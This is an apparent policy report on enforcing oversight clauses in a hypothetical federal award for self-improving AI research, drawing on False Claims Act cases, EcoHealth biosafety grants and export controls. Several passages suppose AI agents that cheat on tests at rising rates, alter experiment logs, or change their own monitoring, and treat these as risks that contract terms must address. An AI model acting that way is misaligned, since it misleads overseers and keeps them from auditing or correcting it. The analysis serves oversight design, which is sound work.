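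Debarment excludes a company from new awards across the executive branch, usually for up to three years. Suspension does the same while the government investigates, normally for up to a year. The company has 30 days to contest either one. The law treats both as protection for the government, not punishment, so a company that has dismissed the people responsible and fixed its controls may avoid them. The Department of Health and Human Services debarred EcoHealth Alliance, a research nonprofit, in 2025. Debarment doesn't automatically end a company's existing contracts, but in the example award it would block the next option unless the agency head found a compelling reason to exercise it.

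A company that disagrees with the contracting officer can file a claim under the Contract Disputes Act. Suppose the agency deducts $150,000 for a missing test. The company submits a written claim and, because it exceeds $100,000, certifies that it makes the claim in good faith. The contracting officer has 60 days to decide or to name a reasonable date for a decision. The company can then appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within a year. Either route often takes more than a year. The contracting officer can't settle an accusation of fraud, which goes to the agency's inspector general and the Justice Department.

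### The False Claims Act

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 to punish contractors who cheated the government during the Civil War. A company breaks it by knowingly asking for federal money on false grounds or making a false statement that matters to such a request. The law covers requests "under a contract or otherwise" (U.S. Code, GPO 2010), so it also applies to grants and other transactions. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a manager who signs a test certificate without looking at the tests could break the law without intending to deceive anyone.

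The company owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. A court can reduce the multiple to two if the company tells investigators everything it knows within 30 days of learning of the violation, cooperates fully, and comes forward before the government starts a case and before it knows of any investigation. The example award sets deadlines of 72 hours or less for reporting serious incidents, so a company that met them and sent the same information to the right investigators would have a good chance of qualifying.

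A private person can also sue on the government's behalf. According to the Legal Information Institute's *31 U.S. Code § 3730* (2018), the suit stays secret for at least 60 days while the government decides whether to take it over, and a court can extend that period. Whistleblowers typically get 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports that they filed a record 1,297 suits that year. These suits matter a lot for AI research because an engineer is more likely than an auditor to know that the company tested one version of the agents and used another.

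### Why paying after a breach weakens the case

A falsehood counts only if it is material, meaning it could influence the government's decision to pay. The leading case, usually called *Escobar*, concerned Yarushka Rivera, a teenager who died after a seizure. Five staff members at a Massachusetts clinic had treated her, and only one was properly licensed. The clinic had billed Medicaid, a public health insurance program, for specific kinds of therapy without disclosing that the other four lacked proper licenses.

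Justice Thomas (2016), in *Universal Health Services, Inc. v. United States*, wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that a bill can be false because of what it leaves out, at least when the omission turns specific statements about the service into misleading half-truths. The court didn't decide whether every bill implies that the company has followed the rules. An invoice that listed only "month 7, $2 million" might therefore be hard to call false, which is a good reason to require a certificate with it.

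The court called the materiality standard "demanding" and described the kinds of evidence that bear on it:

- If the government consistently refuses to pay when companies break a rule, and the defendant knows this, the rule is probably material.
- Calling the rule a condition of payment helps the government but doesn't settle the question. A legal right to refuse payment isn't enough either.
- If the government pays a claim in full despite actually knowing about the violation, that is "very strong evidence" that the rule isn't material.
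- Regularly paying that type of claim in full, with no sign of a change in position, is also strong evidence against the government.

Materiality depends on how the truth would have affected the payer. At oral argument, the government said that if a contract for health services required American-made staplers, a company that hid its use of foreign ones could be liable even if officials routinely paid such bills anyway. The court rejected that argument. If the agency in the example award learned in month 8 that untested agents had done the work in month 7, and then paid in full, the company would argue that the missing tests were as immaterial as the staplers.

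The advocacy group Taxpayers Against Fraud argued in *U.S. ex rel. Escobar v. Universal Health Service II* (2022) that payments made while a suit is pending don't disprove materiality. The appeals court took a similar view when the case came back to it. In Justia's *United States, ex rel. Escobar v. Universal Health Services, Inc* (2016), the court let the family's suit proceed and distinguished hearing an allegation from knowing that it is true.

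Under the oversight terms in the example award, the agency can learn of a breach through tests, audits and incident reports, and each full payment it makes after that strengthens the company's defense. An agency that monitors closely but never acts on what it finds could therefore be in a worse legal position than one that knew nothing.

### What false cybersecurity statements have cost

No published case under the act appears to involve an oversight clause for self-improving AI. The closest comparison is cybersecurity, where contractors also promise technical safeguards that the government can't easily see. In most of the cybersecurity cases under the act, the contractor had promised to follow NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard with 110 security requirements.

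Georgia Tech's case is the most relevant, because it involved research for DARPA and the Air Force. The Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000 to Resolve Civil Cyber-Fraud* describes allegations that a laboratory doing sensitive cyber-defense research had failed to run antivirus software. The university had also reported a security score of 98 for the whole campus, but the government alleged that the score was for a "fictitious" environment and didn't apply to any system that would handle the protected information. An AI company could do something similar by testing a clean copy of its agents while another version did the research.

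Penn State admitted that it lacked certain controls but allegedly gave false dates for adding them, according to the Justice Department's *The Pennsylvania State University Agrees to Pay $1.25M to Resolve False Claims*. The case covered 15 contracts and subcontracts. The Justice Department's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M to Resolve False Claims* concerns an internal development system that Raytheon used on 29 contracts and subcontracts, allegedly without a proper security plan. Nightwing later bought the business and joined the settlement.

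Three more settlements followed in 2026. Starks (2026), in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government over allegedly failing to meet*, reports that ILC, which makes defense and aerospace equipment, allegedly stored sensitive data with a cloud company that lacked proper safeguards. Honeywell's settlement concerned a single network, according to the Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M to Settle False Claims* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Logged Out* (2026) reports that LOGZONE, a small logistics firm, gave itself a perfect score of 110 and that government assessors later gave it −170. The lowest possible score is −203, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act*.

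| Contractor | Settled | Alleged conduct | Amount | Whistleblower's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn State | October 2024 | 2018–2023 | $1,250,000 | $250,000 (20%) |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | May 2025 | 2015–2021 | $8,400,000 | $1,512,000 (18%) |
| Georgia Tech | September 2025 | Until December 2021 | $875,000 | $201,250 (23%) |
| LOGZONE | June 2026 | 2021–2025 | $507,144 | None; a government assessment found the problem |
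| Honeywell Aerospace | September 2026 | 2020–2023 | $2,042,518 | $375,823 (18%) |
| ILC | November 2026 | 2018–2024 | $13,000,000 | $2,350,000 (18%) |

These cases ended in settlements, so no court ruled on whether the contractors broke the law. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Tech settles federal lawsuit after alleged cybersecurity violations* (2025) reports that Georgia Tech denied the accusations. ILC's parent company also settled without admitting liability.

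Settlements in cybersecurity cases have been modest. Smoak (2026), in *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M to Settle Whistleblower-Originated*, calls the $13 million ILC settlement the largest reported in two years of such cases. According to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Announces Highest Ever Annual False Claims Act Recoveries* (2026), nine cybersecurity settlements brought in just over $52 million in fiscal 2025. That is under 1% of the $6.8 billion total for all False Claims Act cases that year, most of which came from health care.

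One reason is that the loss is hard to measure when nobody has stolen anything. Penn State's settlement names no sum as restitution, and Crowell & Moring's *Allegations of a Litany of Lyin’* (2024) suggests that the lack of a data breach may have made it harder to show damages. The government can also narrow a case. Georgia Tech's whistleblowers pointed to hundreds of defense contracts, but the government focused mainly on one laboratory, according to Arnold & Porter's *School’s Back in Session* (2025).

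The cases are also slow. Penn State settled two years after the whistleblower sued, Georgia Tech after three and Raytheon after about four. The example award lasts two years, so any settlement would probably come after the work had ended.

LOGZONE's settlement is harder to reconcile with *Escobar*. Assessors finished their work in February 2024, but the firm apparently kept sending invoices and receiving payments until at least March 2025. LOGZONE could have argued in court that the Navy had paid with full knowledge, but it settled, so the case doesn't show whether that argument would have worked.

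### Six false certificates

Suppose the company in the example award signs a certificate with each invoice from month 7 to month 12, stating that only tested agents did the research. In fact, newer and untested versions did much of it. Six invoices of $2 million put $12 million at issue. If the whole amount counts as the government's loss, the ceiling is:

$$6 \times \$2\text{ million} \times 3 = \$36\text{ million}$$

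The penalties for each claim add little. Adjustments for inflation had raised the maximum to $28,619 per claim by 2025, so six false invoices would add at most about $172,000.

It is harder to say whether the whole $12 million counts, and appeals courts have given different answers in different settings. In *United States ex rel. Feldman v. van Gorp* (2012), the Second Circuit let the government recover all the money it had paid under a research training grant after false statements, because the government had received nothing tangible that a court could value. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the D.C. Circuit held that a jury must consider the value of the services the government received. The company in the example award would cite the second case and point to working agents, while the government would reply that it can't trust results from untested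 agents.

| What counts as the loss | Loss | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six invoices | $12 million | $24 million | $36 million |
| The same share of payments as LOGZONE's restitution (37%) | $4.5 million | $8.9 million | $13.4 million |
| Six skipped tests at $150,000 each | $0.9 million | $1.8 million | $2.7 million |
| Nothing the government can prove | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The doubled column is probably the best guide to a settlement. LOGZONE paid exactly twice its restitution. Raytheon did too, based on the $4.2 million in restitution reported in the Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *Price of Fraud*, although the Air Force describes the rest as interest. On LOGZONE's terms, the example company would pay about $8.9 million, a quarter of the ceiling. The ceiling is nearly three times what ILC paid and 41 times what Georgia Tech paid.

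Even $36 million is small for a leading AI company. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. At that rate, $36 million would pay for roughly two days, and $8.9 million for about 11 hours. Skipping the tests would save such a company time but not money, since the agency reimburses their cost. If finishing a commercial model a month earlier were worth $100 million to the company, a $36 million penalty wouldn't deter it, even if the penalty were certain. The same penalty would weigh much more heavily on a start-up or university laboratory.

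The company can lose just as much revenue if the agency declines the options. At the month 6 gate, the agency can withhold $36 million of future work without proving anything in court. The company's real loss is less than $36 million because it also avoids the cost of doing that work, but the loss comes within weeks.

### Terms that would strengthen the government's case

Better drafting can't raise the statutory ceiling, but it can make a violation easier to prove. The example award could include the following terms:

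> (a) With each invoice, a named manager must certify that during the month only accepted versions, or versions awaiting their weekly test, did covered research; that the company kept every record the audit clause requires; and that it reported every reportable incident it knew of. The manager must list any exceptions.
>
> (b) The agency is paying for research that is done by tested agents and completely recorded. It would not pay in full for work if it knew that the company had breached one of the duties in paragraph (a) in doing it.
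>
> (c) Payment does not waive a breach. Within 15 working days of learning of a breach, the contracting officer must state in writing whether the agency will reduce the payment, require a correction or waive the breach, and why.

**Precise duties** come first, because nobody can prove that a promise to "develop the agents responsibly" was false. An auditor can check compliance with paragraph (a) against the hashes in the experiment log. Claims in cybersecurity cases can also be checked, since a company that reports a score of 110 is claiming to meet every requirement.

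The signed certificate gives the government a specific statement to challenge, which avoids the question that *Escobar* left open. It also makes one person responsible for asking whether the statement is true. An honest company will sometimes break a rule by accident, and the list of exceptions gives it a way to say so. Other kinds of certificates are becoming common in federal awards, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *False Claims Act Settlements Set New Record*.

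Paragraph (b) states that the duties are material. A 2025 executive order on biological research requires a similar statement in life-science awards. After *Escobar*, a court will treat the statement as evidence of materiality but not as proof. The paragraph is more convincing if it covers only three duties and explains why the agency cares about them. If the contract called every term material, including the format of the monthly report, a judge would have good reason to ignore the label.

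Paragraph (c) does the most to protect the government's case, but only if the contracting officer follows it. A no-waiver clause for payments may preserve the agency's rights under the contract, but it can't change what the agency's behavior suggests about whether the breach was material. *Escobar* refers to claims the government pays "in full", so even a small deduction should help. If untested agents did the work in month 7, the agency could deduct the $150,000 cost of the missing test, demand a correction and pay the rest. That would keep the research going without suggesting that the agency didn't care about the breach.

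Officials may find paragraph (c) uncomfortable because it also creates a record of every breach they forgive. If the agency waives the same duty four months in a row, the company will use the waiver letters to argue that the duty wasn't material, and it will probably be right.

### The company's likely defenses

**The contract was unclear.** The company might say it understood "version" to mean a new base model, so its updated agents didn't need another test. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that this kind of defense depends on what the company actually believed at the time, not on whether its lawyers can later find a reasonable reading. If engineers had written "this needs the full test, but we don't have time" in internal messages, the defense would probably fail. If the company had asked the contracting officer about the term and received no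 answer, it would have a much better case.

The company could also argue that the breach was minor. Three untested experiments out of 3,000 probably wouldn't be a material breach, but 1,500 probably would be. Failing to improve the agents wouldn't be a breach, because a cost-reimbursement research contract normally requires the company's best efforts, not a particular result.

If a whistleblower brought the case, the company might argue that private suits under the act are unconstitutional. A trial court in Florida accepted that argument in 2024. An appeals court overturned the decision on September 1, 2026, but sent two other constitutional arguments back to the trial court, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions on FCA* (2026). Similar challenges are pending in two more appeals courts, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov,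 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. If one succeeded, the Justice Department could still sue, but it would have to find more of the cases itself. Whistleblowers started five of the six cases in the table above. A state university has a further defense, because the Supreme Court held in 2000 that private persons can't use the act to sue a state.

The newest defense would be that an AI agent caused the falsehood, for example by altering the experiment log, and that the manager signed the certificate believing the log was accurate. Liability depends on what the company knew, and courts have rarely had to decide whether an AI system's "knowledge" counts as the company's. The government would do better to focus on the manager. If the company had already caught its agents falsifying records and the manager signed without checking, that looks like reckless disregard.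 If the company had kept the logs where the agents couldn't edit them and had no warning of a problem, it probably didn't break the law, although the agency could still reject the work and refuse to pay for it.

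## How well conditions on biosafety grants have held

No oversight clause for self-improving AI has been published, so the best evidence on whether such clauses would hold comes from other fields. Biology has one of the longest records, since US funders have attached safety conditions to genetic research for about 50 years. Many of those grants paid for experiments whose results nobody could fully predict, as the example award would.

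### The NIH Guidelines

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has Guidelines for research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids (DNA or RNA that people have recombined or made artificially). The Guidelines bind laboratories because NIH makes them a term of its awards, not because they are law. NIH (2026) summarizes the main duties in a comparison with a proposed replacement.

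Each institution must register a biosafety committee with NIH and update its details every year. The committee reviews experiments and needs NIH's approval to let a laboratory lower its containment level. The institution has 30 days to report significant accidents, illnesses and violations. It must immediately report overt exposures at biosafety level 2, and even possible exposures at levels 3 and 4, which are for the most dangerous agents. The public can request these reports under the freedom of information law.

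A university that receives NIH support for recombinant research must apply the NIH Guidelines to all its research of this kind, including projects that a company pays for. If it doesn't, NIH can cut funding for its other recombinant work too. Few universities could replace NIH's money, but a large AI company could refuse such broad terms.

Privately funded work is exempt from the NIH Guidelines when the institution as a whole receives no NIH support. A biotechnology company without that support can follow the Guidelines voluntarily, but NIH has no grant to withhold if the company stops. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports the same gap in a newer US policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA and calls on Congress to close it.

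The Guidelines also exclude some risky work inside universities because they define their scope by technique. For example, they don't cover an experiment on an unmodified strain of a dangerous bacterium, since it isn't recombinant research. The draft replacement would cover unmodified agents that cause human disease. It would also make institutions post all their incident reports online, but would no longer require them to send the minor ones to NIH. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) invited comments on the draft until October 19, and the current Guidelines stay in force until NIH finalizes the replacement.

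### The tenfold rule in the EcoHealth grant

In May 2014, NIH gave EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, a five-year grant to study how bat coronaviruses might start infecting people. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, which experimented on hybrid viruses.

The *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025) from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, recounts the grant's history. In May 2016, NIH asked whether the work fell under a funding pause then in force for experiments that might make certain viruses more dangerous. EcoHealth replied that its hybrids were very unlikely to cause disease, and offered to stop and tell NIH if one grew much better than expected. In July, NIH accepted this and made the offer a condition of the grant. If a hybrid grew more than 1 log (ten times) better than its parent strain, EcoHealth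 had to "stop all experiments with these viruses" and send NIH the data.

This clause was fairly good because it set a numerical limit on viral growth, required work to stop if a virus exceeded it, and named the officials to notify. But it didn't specify which cells or animals to measure growth in, or how long after infection to measure it, so people could argue about whether a virus had exceeded the limit.

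NIH then weakened the condition in its award notices. It left the condition out of the notice for the year beginning June 2017 by mistake. It restored the condition the next year, but EcoHealth now only had to notify NIH "immediately" and no longer had to stop. The comparison had also changed from the parent strain to "wild type strains". *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an HHS Office of Inspector General audit of three EcoHealth grants, found that NIH never clearly defined the process or deadline for immediate notification.

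### The late report and the missing notebooks

EcoHealth's report on the fifth year of research, which ended on May 31, 2019, was due that September, but NIH renewed the grant in July. EcoHealth didn't submit the report, and its president, Peter Daszak, later wrote in an email that "when it was re-funded, we assumed we didn't need to". EcoHealth's official explanation was that NIH's online system had locked it out. NIH's logs contained no record of a lockout and showed that EcoHealth had used the system on 72 days over the next two years.

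NIH's procedures required it to follow up within 30 days of the deadline. NIH took almost 22 months to do so, and in the meantime it awarded EcoHealth two new grants.

In April 2020, while reviewing allegations that COVID-19 had come from the Wuhan institute, NIH had also tried to end the coronavirus grant for a different reason, terminating it "for convenience". The HHS Office of Inspector General points out that this wasn't a valid ground for ending a grant, and that NIH had failed to tell EcoHealth about its right to appeal. EcoHealth appealed anyway. In July, NIH reinstated the grant and suspended it in the same letter, citing biosafety concerns.

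When the fifth-year report finally arrived in August 2021, NIH concluded that one experiment had probably broken the tenfold limit. EcoHealth disagreed and said it had reported the same experiment in April 2018. If it was the same experiment, it took place while the condition was missing from the award notice, although HHS treated the condition as applying throughout. NIH thought the two reports more likely described different experiments. The auditors didn't assess the science, but they agreed with NIH that including a result in an annual report isn't immediate notification. NIH told the auditors it didn't believe either experiment was connected with COVID-19.

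The original laboratory notebooks might have settled the dispute. NIH asked for them in November 2021 and again in January 2022. EcoHealth had no copies, so it forwarded the requests to the Wuhan Institute of Virology and received nothing. Its staff had met the institute's staff at least 20 times between 2014 and 2019, but apparently never collected the records.

The official accounts conflict on whether EcoHealth had a contractual right to the notebooks. The auditors found that EcoHealth's subawards let it examine the Wuhan institute's records, but NIH wrote in August 2022 that the Wuhan agreement lacked the access clause that federal rules require. The clause might not have helped much, since the institute was no longer cooperating and the US government had little power over it once funding stopped.

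| Date | Event | Months since the fifth year of research ended |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2019 | The progress report is due | 4 |
| July 23, 2021 | NIH tells EcoHealth that the report is late | 26 |
| August 3, 2021 | EcoHealth submits it | 26 |
| November 5, 2021 | NIH requests the notebooks | 29 |
| August 19, 2022 | NIH terminates the Wuhan subaward | 39 |
| September 19, 2023 | HHS debars the Wuhan institute for ten years | 52 |
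| May 15, 2024 | HHS suspends EcoHealth from new awards | 60 |
| January 17, 2025 | HHS debars EcoHealth for five years | 68 |

HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum for EcoHealth Alliance, Inc. (EHA)* (2024) began the case against EcoHealth. The department also took action against EcoHealth's president in its *Action Referral Memorandum for the Debarment of Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025). EcoHealth fired Daszak eleven days before it was debarred, and offered to appoint an independent monitor and give up recombinant virus research. HHS decided that these changes came too late to be believable. EcoHealth's debarment counts from its 2024 suspension, so it lasts until May 14, 2029.

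If the company in the example award broke a condition in month 6 and the government moved at the same speed, the suspension would come in about month 66, three and a half years after the award ended.

### The pause from 2014 to 2017

The funding pause that NIH asked EcoHealth about began on October 17, 2014. It covered experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air between mammals. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) cites a series of biosafety incidents at federal laboratories as the reason for reassessing this research.

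The pause cut off funding for 21 studies, according to Discover magazine. NIH later made exceptions for ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS, so about half stayed paused.

In a Q&A about the pause, HHS said that work under contracts had been stopped, while work already under way with grant money was subject to a voluntary pause. The government could refuse to release new money in either case, but only the contracts seem to have given it a ready way to halt work it had already paid for. This is another reason to use a contract for the example award.

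The pause ended after 38 months, on December 19, 2017, with NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). The White House had published principles for a replacement that January, but HHS took another 11 months to write its own framework. According to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, experts generally welcomed the result, though some thought it left important questions open, such as how to publish risky findings responsibly.

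### From the 2017 framework to the 2025 order

Under the 2017 framework, NIH staff screened proposals for work that might create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic virus. They could refer these proposals to a department-level group, which weighed the risks and benefits before NIH decided whether to fund them. In an early statement, NIH mentioned two proposals that the group had reviewed.

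The framework had a gap at the first step, because the agency that wanted to fund the research also decided whether anyone else should examine it. NIH's infectious disease institute told its staff to "err on the side of inclusion", but NIH didn't refer any of the three EcoHealth grants in the audit. For the one on Nipah virus, it gave the auditors no documents showing that it had considered a referral. The auditors didn't judge whether these decisions were scientifically right.

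In May 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) replaced the 2017 framework and two older policies with a single policy. It divided risky research into two categories, and NIH said it wouldn't fund either in seven countries, including China and Russia. The U.S. government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) set May 6, 2025 as the effective date, which gave institutions a year to prepare.

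On May 5, 2025, the day before the policy took effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required a replacement within 120 days, but the replacement took 441 days. Meanwhile, NIH ended support for "dangerous gain-of-function" research in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended support for the rest, as the University of Maine explained to its researchers.

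The order also changed the terms of federal awards for life-science research. Recipients must agree that compliance is material to the government's payment decisions under the False Claims Act. An agency may treat a researcher's violation as the employer's too. Either the researcher or the employer can lose current funding immediately and be barred from federal life-science money for up to five years. These terms might have sped up the EcoHealth case, but they wouldn't have produced the notebooks or made NIH notice the missing report.

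### What is in force in late 2026

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026), bans federal funding for seven kinds of dangerous work, such as making a biological agent more transmissible, if the research could seriously harm society. An independent body must review research that might have such a result, normally within 90 days.

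| Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| NIH Guidelines | In force as a term of NIH awards |
| Draft NIH biosafety policy | Comments closed on October 19; not final |
| Policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 | Replaced in July 2026 |
| Executive Order 14292 | In force, including the suspension of flagged projects |
| July 2026 policy | In force, but agencies are still putting it into practice |

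One passage of the policy gave agencies until mid-November to issue guidance, while another gives them until mid-January. NIH doesn't appear to have published any yet. The new award terms are also due by mid-January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects paused until NIH has its own requirements in place. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article, reports that 40 projects were still paused in September, about half of them on tuberculosis.

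Several parts of the policy address problems from the EcoHealth case. A researcher whose work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must halt it and notify the funder within 24 hours, a much clearer deadline than "immediately". Agencies must send the review body researchers' declarations about whether their proposals are risky, even when the answer is no, so an agency can't decide on its own that a proposal needs no further review. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* highlights the new limits on work abroad, which rule out another subaward to a laboratory in China.

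However, the policy has no equivalent of the tenfold rule. It applies to any biological agent, and work counts as potentially dangerous if experts would see a "non-trivial likelihood" of one of the listed results. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict.

The policy still places few limits on privately funded research. An institution that receives federal life-science funding must report its privately funded risky research every year, but the policy only encourages it to stop that research. Institutions without federal funding don't have to report anything, although ignoring the policy could make it harder for them to get federal money later. The government acknowledges in a footnote that it would need a new law to stop all such research.

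### What worked and what failed

The tenfold rule helped NIH prove its case afterward but not catch the problem in time. Because the limit was numerical, NIH could point to a specific breach on a graph two years later. Even the Democratic staff of the congressional committee investigating EcoHealth, who rejected the claim that it had caused the pandemic, thought its results arguably exceeded the limit. A condition to "avoid dangerous experiments" would have been far harder to enforce. But only the Wuhan laboratory could see the measurement when it was made, so nobody in Washington could act on it then. The example award's limits on cheating would have the same weakness without the transcripts.

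Control of money worked best when the government used it before paying. During the pause, NIH could withhold new funding from 21 studies without proving that anyone had broken a rule. It lost much of that power over EcoHealth by renewing the grant before the fifth-year report was due. A decision gate avoids this mistake. The two new grants in 2020 also show that one program can keep paying a recipient that has failed to report to another. The agency should check the company's record on its other awards before each gate.

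Self-reporting failed in the EcoHealth case, and the 2026 policy still depends on it. A researcher declares whether a proposal is risky, and the review body may audit up to 25% of the negative declarations each year. If a researcher made one false declaration a year and the body always audited the full 25%, it would have a 58% chance of checking at least one of them within three years:

$$1 - 0.75^3 \approx 0.58$$

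The reviewers would still have to recognize the declaration as false. The example award's sample covers a similar share, 100 of 500 experiments a month (20%), but it consists of the work itself rather than a researcher's description of it.

Conditions on foreign subawards failed because NIH had no direct relationship with the Wuhan institute, and EcoHealth had little power over it. The institute's ten-year debarment came more than three years after NIH had told EcoHealth to stop funding it, so the institute probably lost very little. An AI company that sent agent training to a foreign affiliate would create the same problem. The example award requires monthly copies of subcontractors' records, which would help only until the affiliate stopped sending them. The agency should then be able to immediately refuse to pay for the affiliate's work.

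Slow review hurt both oversight and research. NIH didn't learn about a possible breach for two years, while researchers whose work may be fairly safe have waited more than a year for new rules. Critics question the pause on so many tuberculosis projects because the disease spreads slowly and is treatable. The example award's ten-day deadline for restart decisions should prevent waits like these.

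### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Biosafety rules can distinguish between designing a dangerous virus and making one. The 2026 policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even if it designs new biological agents, unless the work involves a country or organization of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a government group will instead monitor the use of AI in biology. Self-improving AI has no similar boundary, because when AI agents write and train their successor, the computational work produces the dangerous system itself, ready to run.

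A tenfold rule would also work badly for a system that changes repeatedly. If each version of the agents cheated twice as often as its parent, no version would break a tenfold limit measured against its parent. But a cheating rate that started at 0.8% would reach 12.8% after four new versions, a 16-fold increase. Comparing every version with the first would catch this, and the example award's fixed limit of 12 cheats in 1,000 runs would catch it sooner.

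Agencies that fund self-improving AI also have much less time to react. NIH took nearly 22 months to ask about one missing report. At 500 experiments a month, the agents in the example award would run about 11,000 experiments in that time.

Record-keeping could be easier in AI research, because software can log every experiment automatically, whereas NIH depended on notebooks in another country. But AI agents may be able to edit their own logs, a risk that doesn't arise with viruses.

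Finally, grant conditions are only one of the controls on biosafety. Separate federal rules restrict who may possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, regardless of who funds the research, and the 2026 policy leaves those rules in place. A laboratory that gives up its grant still has to follow them, whereas an AI company that gives up the example award would be free of nearly all the duties in it.

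## How well controls on export-restricted research have held

The strength of conditions on biosafety grants depends on the agency's willingness to cut off funding. Export controls are stronger because knowingly violating them is a federal crime, whether or not a contract mentions them. US universities and defense contractors have worked under these controls for decades.

### Two sets of rules

The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the military items on the US Munitions List, including technical data needed to design, build or test a listed weapon. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover items with both civilian and military uses, such as advanced chips, and most ordinary commercial goods. The Commerce Department keeps a list of controlled items and can require a license to export them, under a 2018 law that GAO's *Applicability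 of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) summarizes.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the EAR rule on "deemed exports", under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A professor in Ohio who shows a controlled chip design to a Chinese doctoral student may need the same license as for sending it to China. ITAR is stricter and counts every country where the person has ever held citizenship. Neither treats US permanent residents as foreign persons.

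### How contracts bring the rules into research

The Pentagon puts DFARS 252.225-7048, *Export-Controlled Items* (2013), in all its contracts. The contractor must comply with the export laws and put the same clause in every subcontract. According to FindLaw's *Export–Controlled Items*, nothing in the contract adds to those laws or waives them. The clause is therefore mostly a reminder, although breaking it is also a breach of contract. The oversight clauses in the example award must impose new duties, because no export law requires a company to test each version of its agents.

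DFARS 252.204-7000 creates a new duty. Under its 2016 text, the contractor must get the contracting officer's written approval before releasing any unclassified information about the contract outside its own organization, and must request that approval at least ten business days before the release. The rule doesn't apply to information that is already public, or to results of a project that involves no covered defense information and that the contracting officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research.

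Companies and universities often carry out these duties through a technology control plan. A typical plan lists the people who may see the controlled material, along with their citizenship, and restricts the work to a locked room and the files to a drive that only those people can open. In the example award, a locked room would achieve little, because the research happens on a computing cluster and the agents read most of the files. If an agent had access to controlled data, anyone who could question it might be able to extract the data, so the plan would have to limit who can prompt each agent and read its transcripts.

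### The exemption for fundamental research

National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985, protects fundamental research from most of these restrictions. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as opposed to proprietary research and industrial development. The directive's policy is to leave these results unrestricted as far as possible, and to classify them if national security requires control.

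The EAR and the ITAR both contain an exemption for fundamental research. The EAR exempts technology and software from such research if the researchers are free to publish them. A sponsor may briefly review a paper to protect a patent or remove the sponsor's confidential information, but a general right to block publication ends the exemption. The ITAR exemption covers only accredited US universities and colleges. An institution loses it by accepting limits on publication or by taking government money with specific controls on who may see the results. Neither exemption covers controlled material that the researchers were given at the start.

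Suppose the company in the example award offers a university a $3 million subcontract to study how the agents change their own monitoring. Four of the laboratory's nine researchers are foreign nationals, and the subcontract requires the agency's approval before publication. The university could decline, or it could accept and either get licenses for the four researchers or keep them away from anything that turns out to be controlled. If it accepts, its doctoral students might be unable to publish their theses. Some universities do restricted work at a separate site, as MIT does at Lincoln Laboratory, but most don't have one.

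It would be better to drop the approval rule for the university's part of the work, since most of the oversight terms don't need it. The university can test agents, keep logs and report incidents and still be free to publish. The agency's secret test tasks are an exception, because publishing them would spoil later tests. A short review that only removed those tasks would probably be compatible with the EAR exemption. A ban on releasing the weights of an agent that had failed its tests would be a sensible safety rule, but it would also limit what the university can publish, so the university might lose the exemption for at least those weights.

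### The Roth case

John Reece Roth was an electrical engineering professor at the University of Tennessee and an expert on plasma, a gas that conducts electricity. In May 2004, the Air Force awarded a contract to Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a Knoxville company in which Roth owned a minority stake, to develop plasma actuators, devices that could help steer small military drones. The company would design the actuators in Phase I, then test them in a wind tunnel and on a non-military aircraft in Phase II.

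The contract terms were clear, according to the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Roth* (2011). The money came from the Pentagon's applied research budget, and Roth knew that such funding implied export controls. He signed a subcontract acknowledging that the controls applied to Phase II. The contract and subcontract incorporated rules barring foreign nationals from the project, and the Air Force identified particular reports as controlled.

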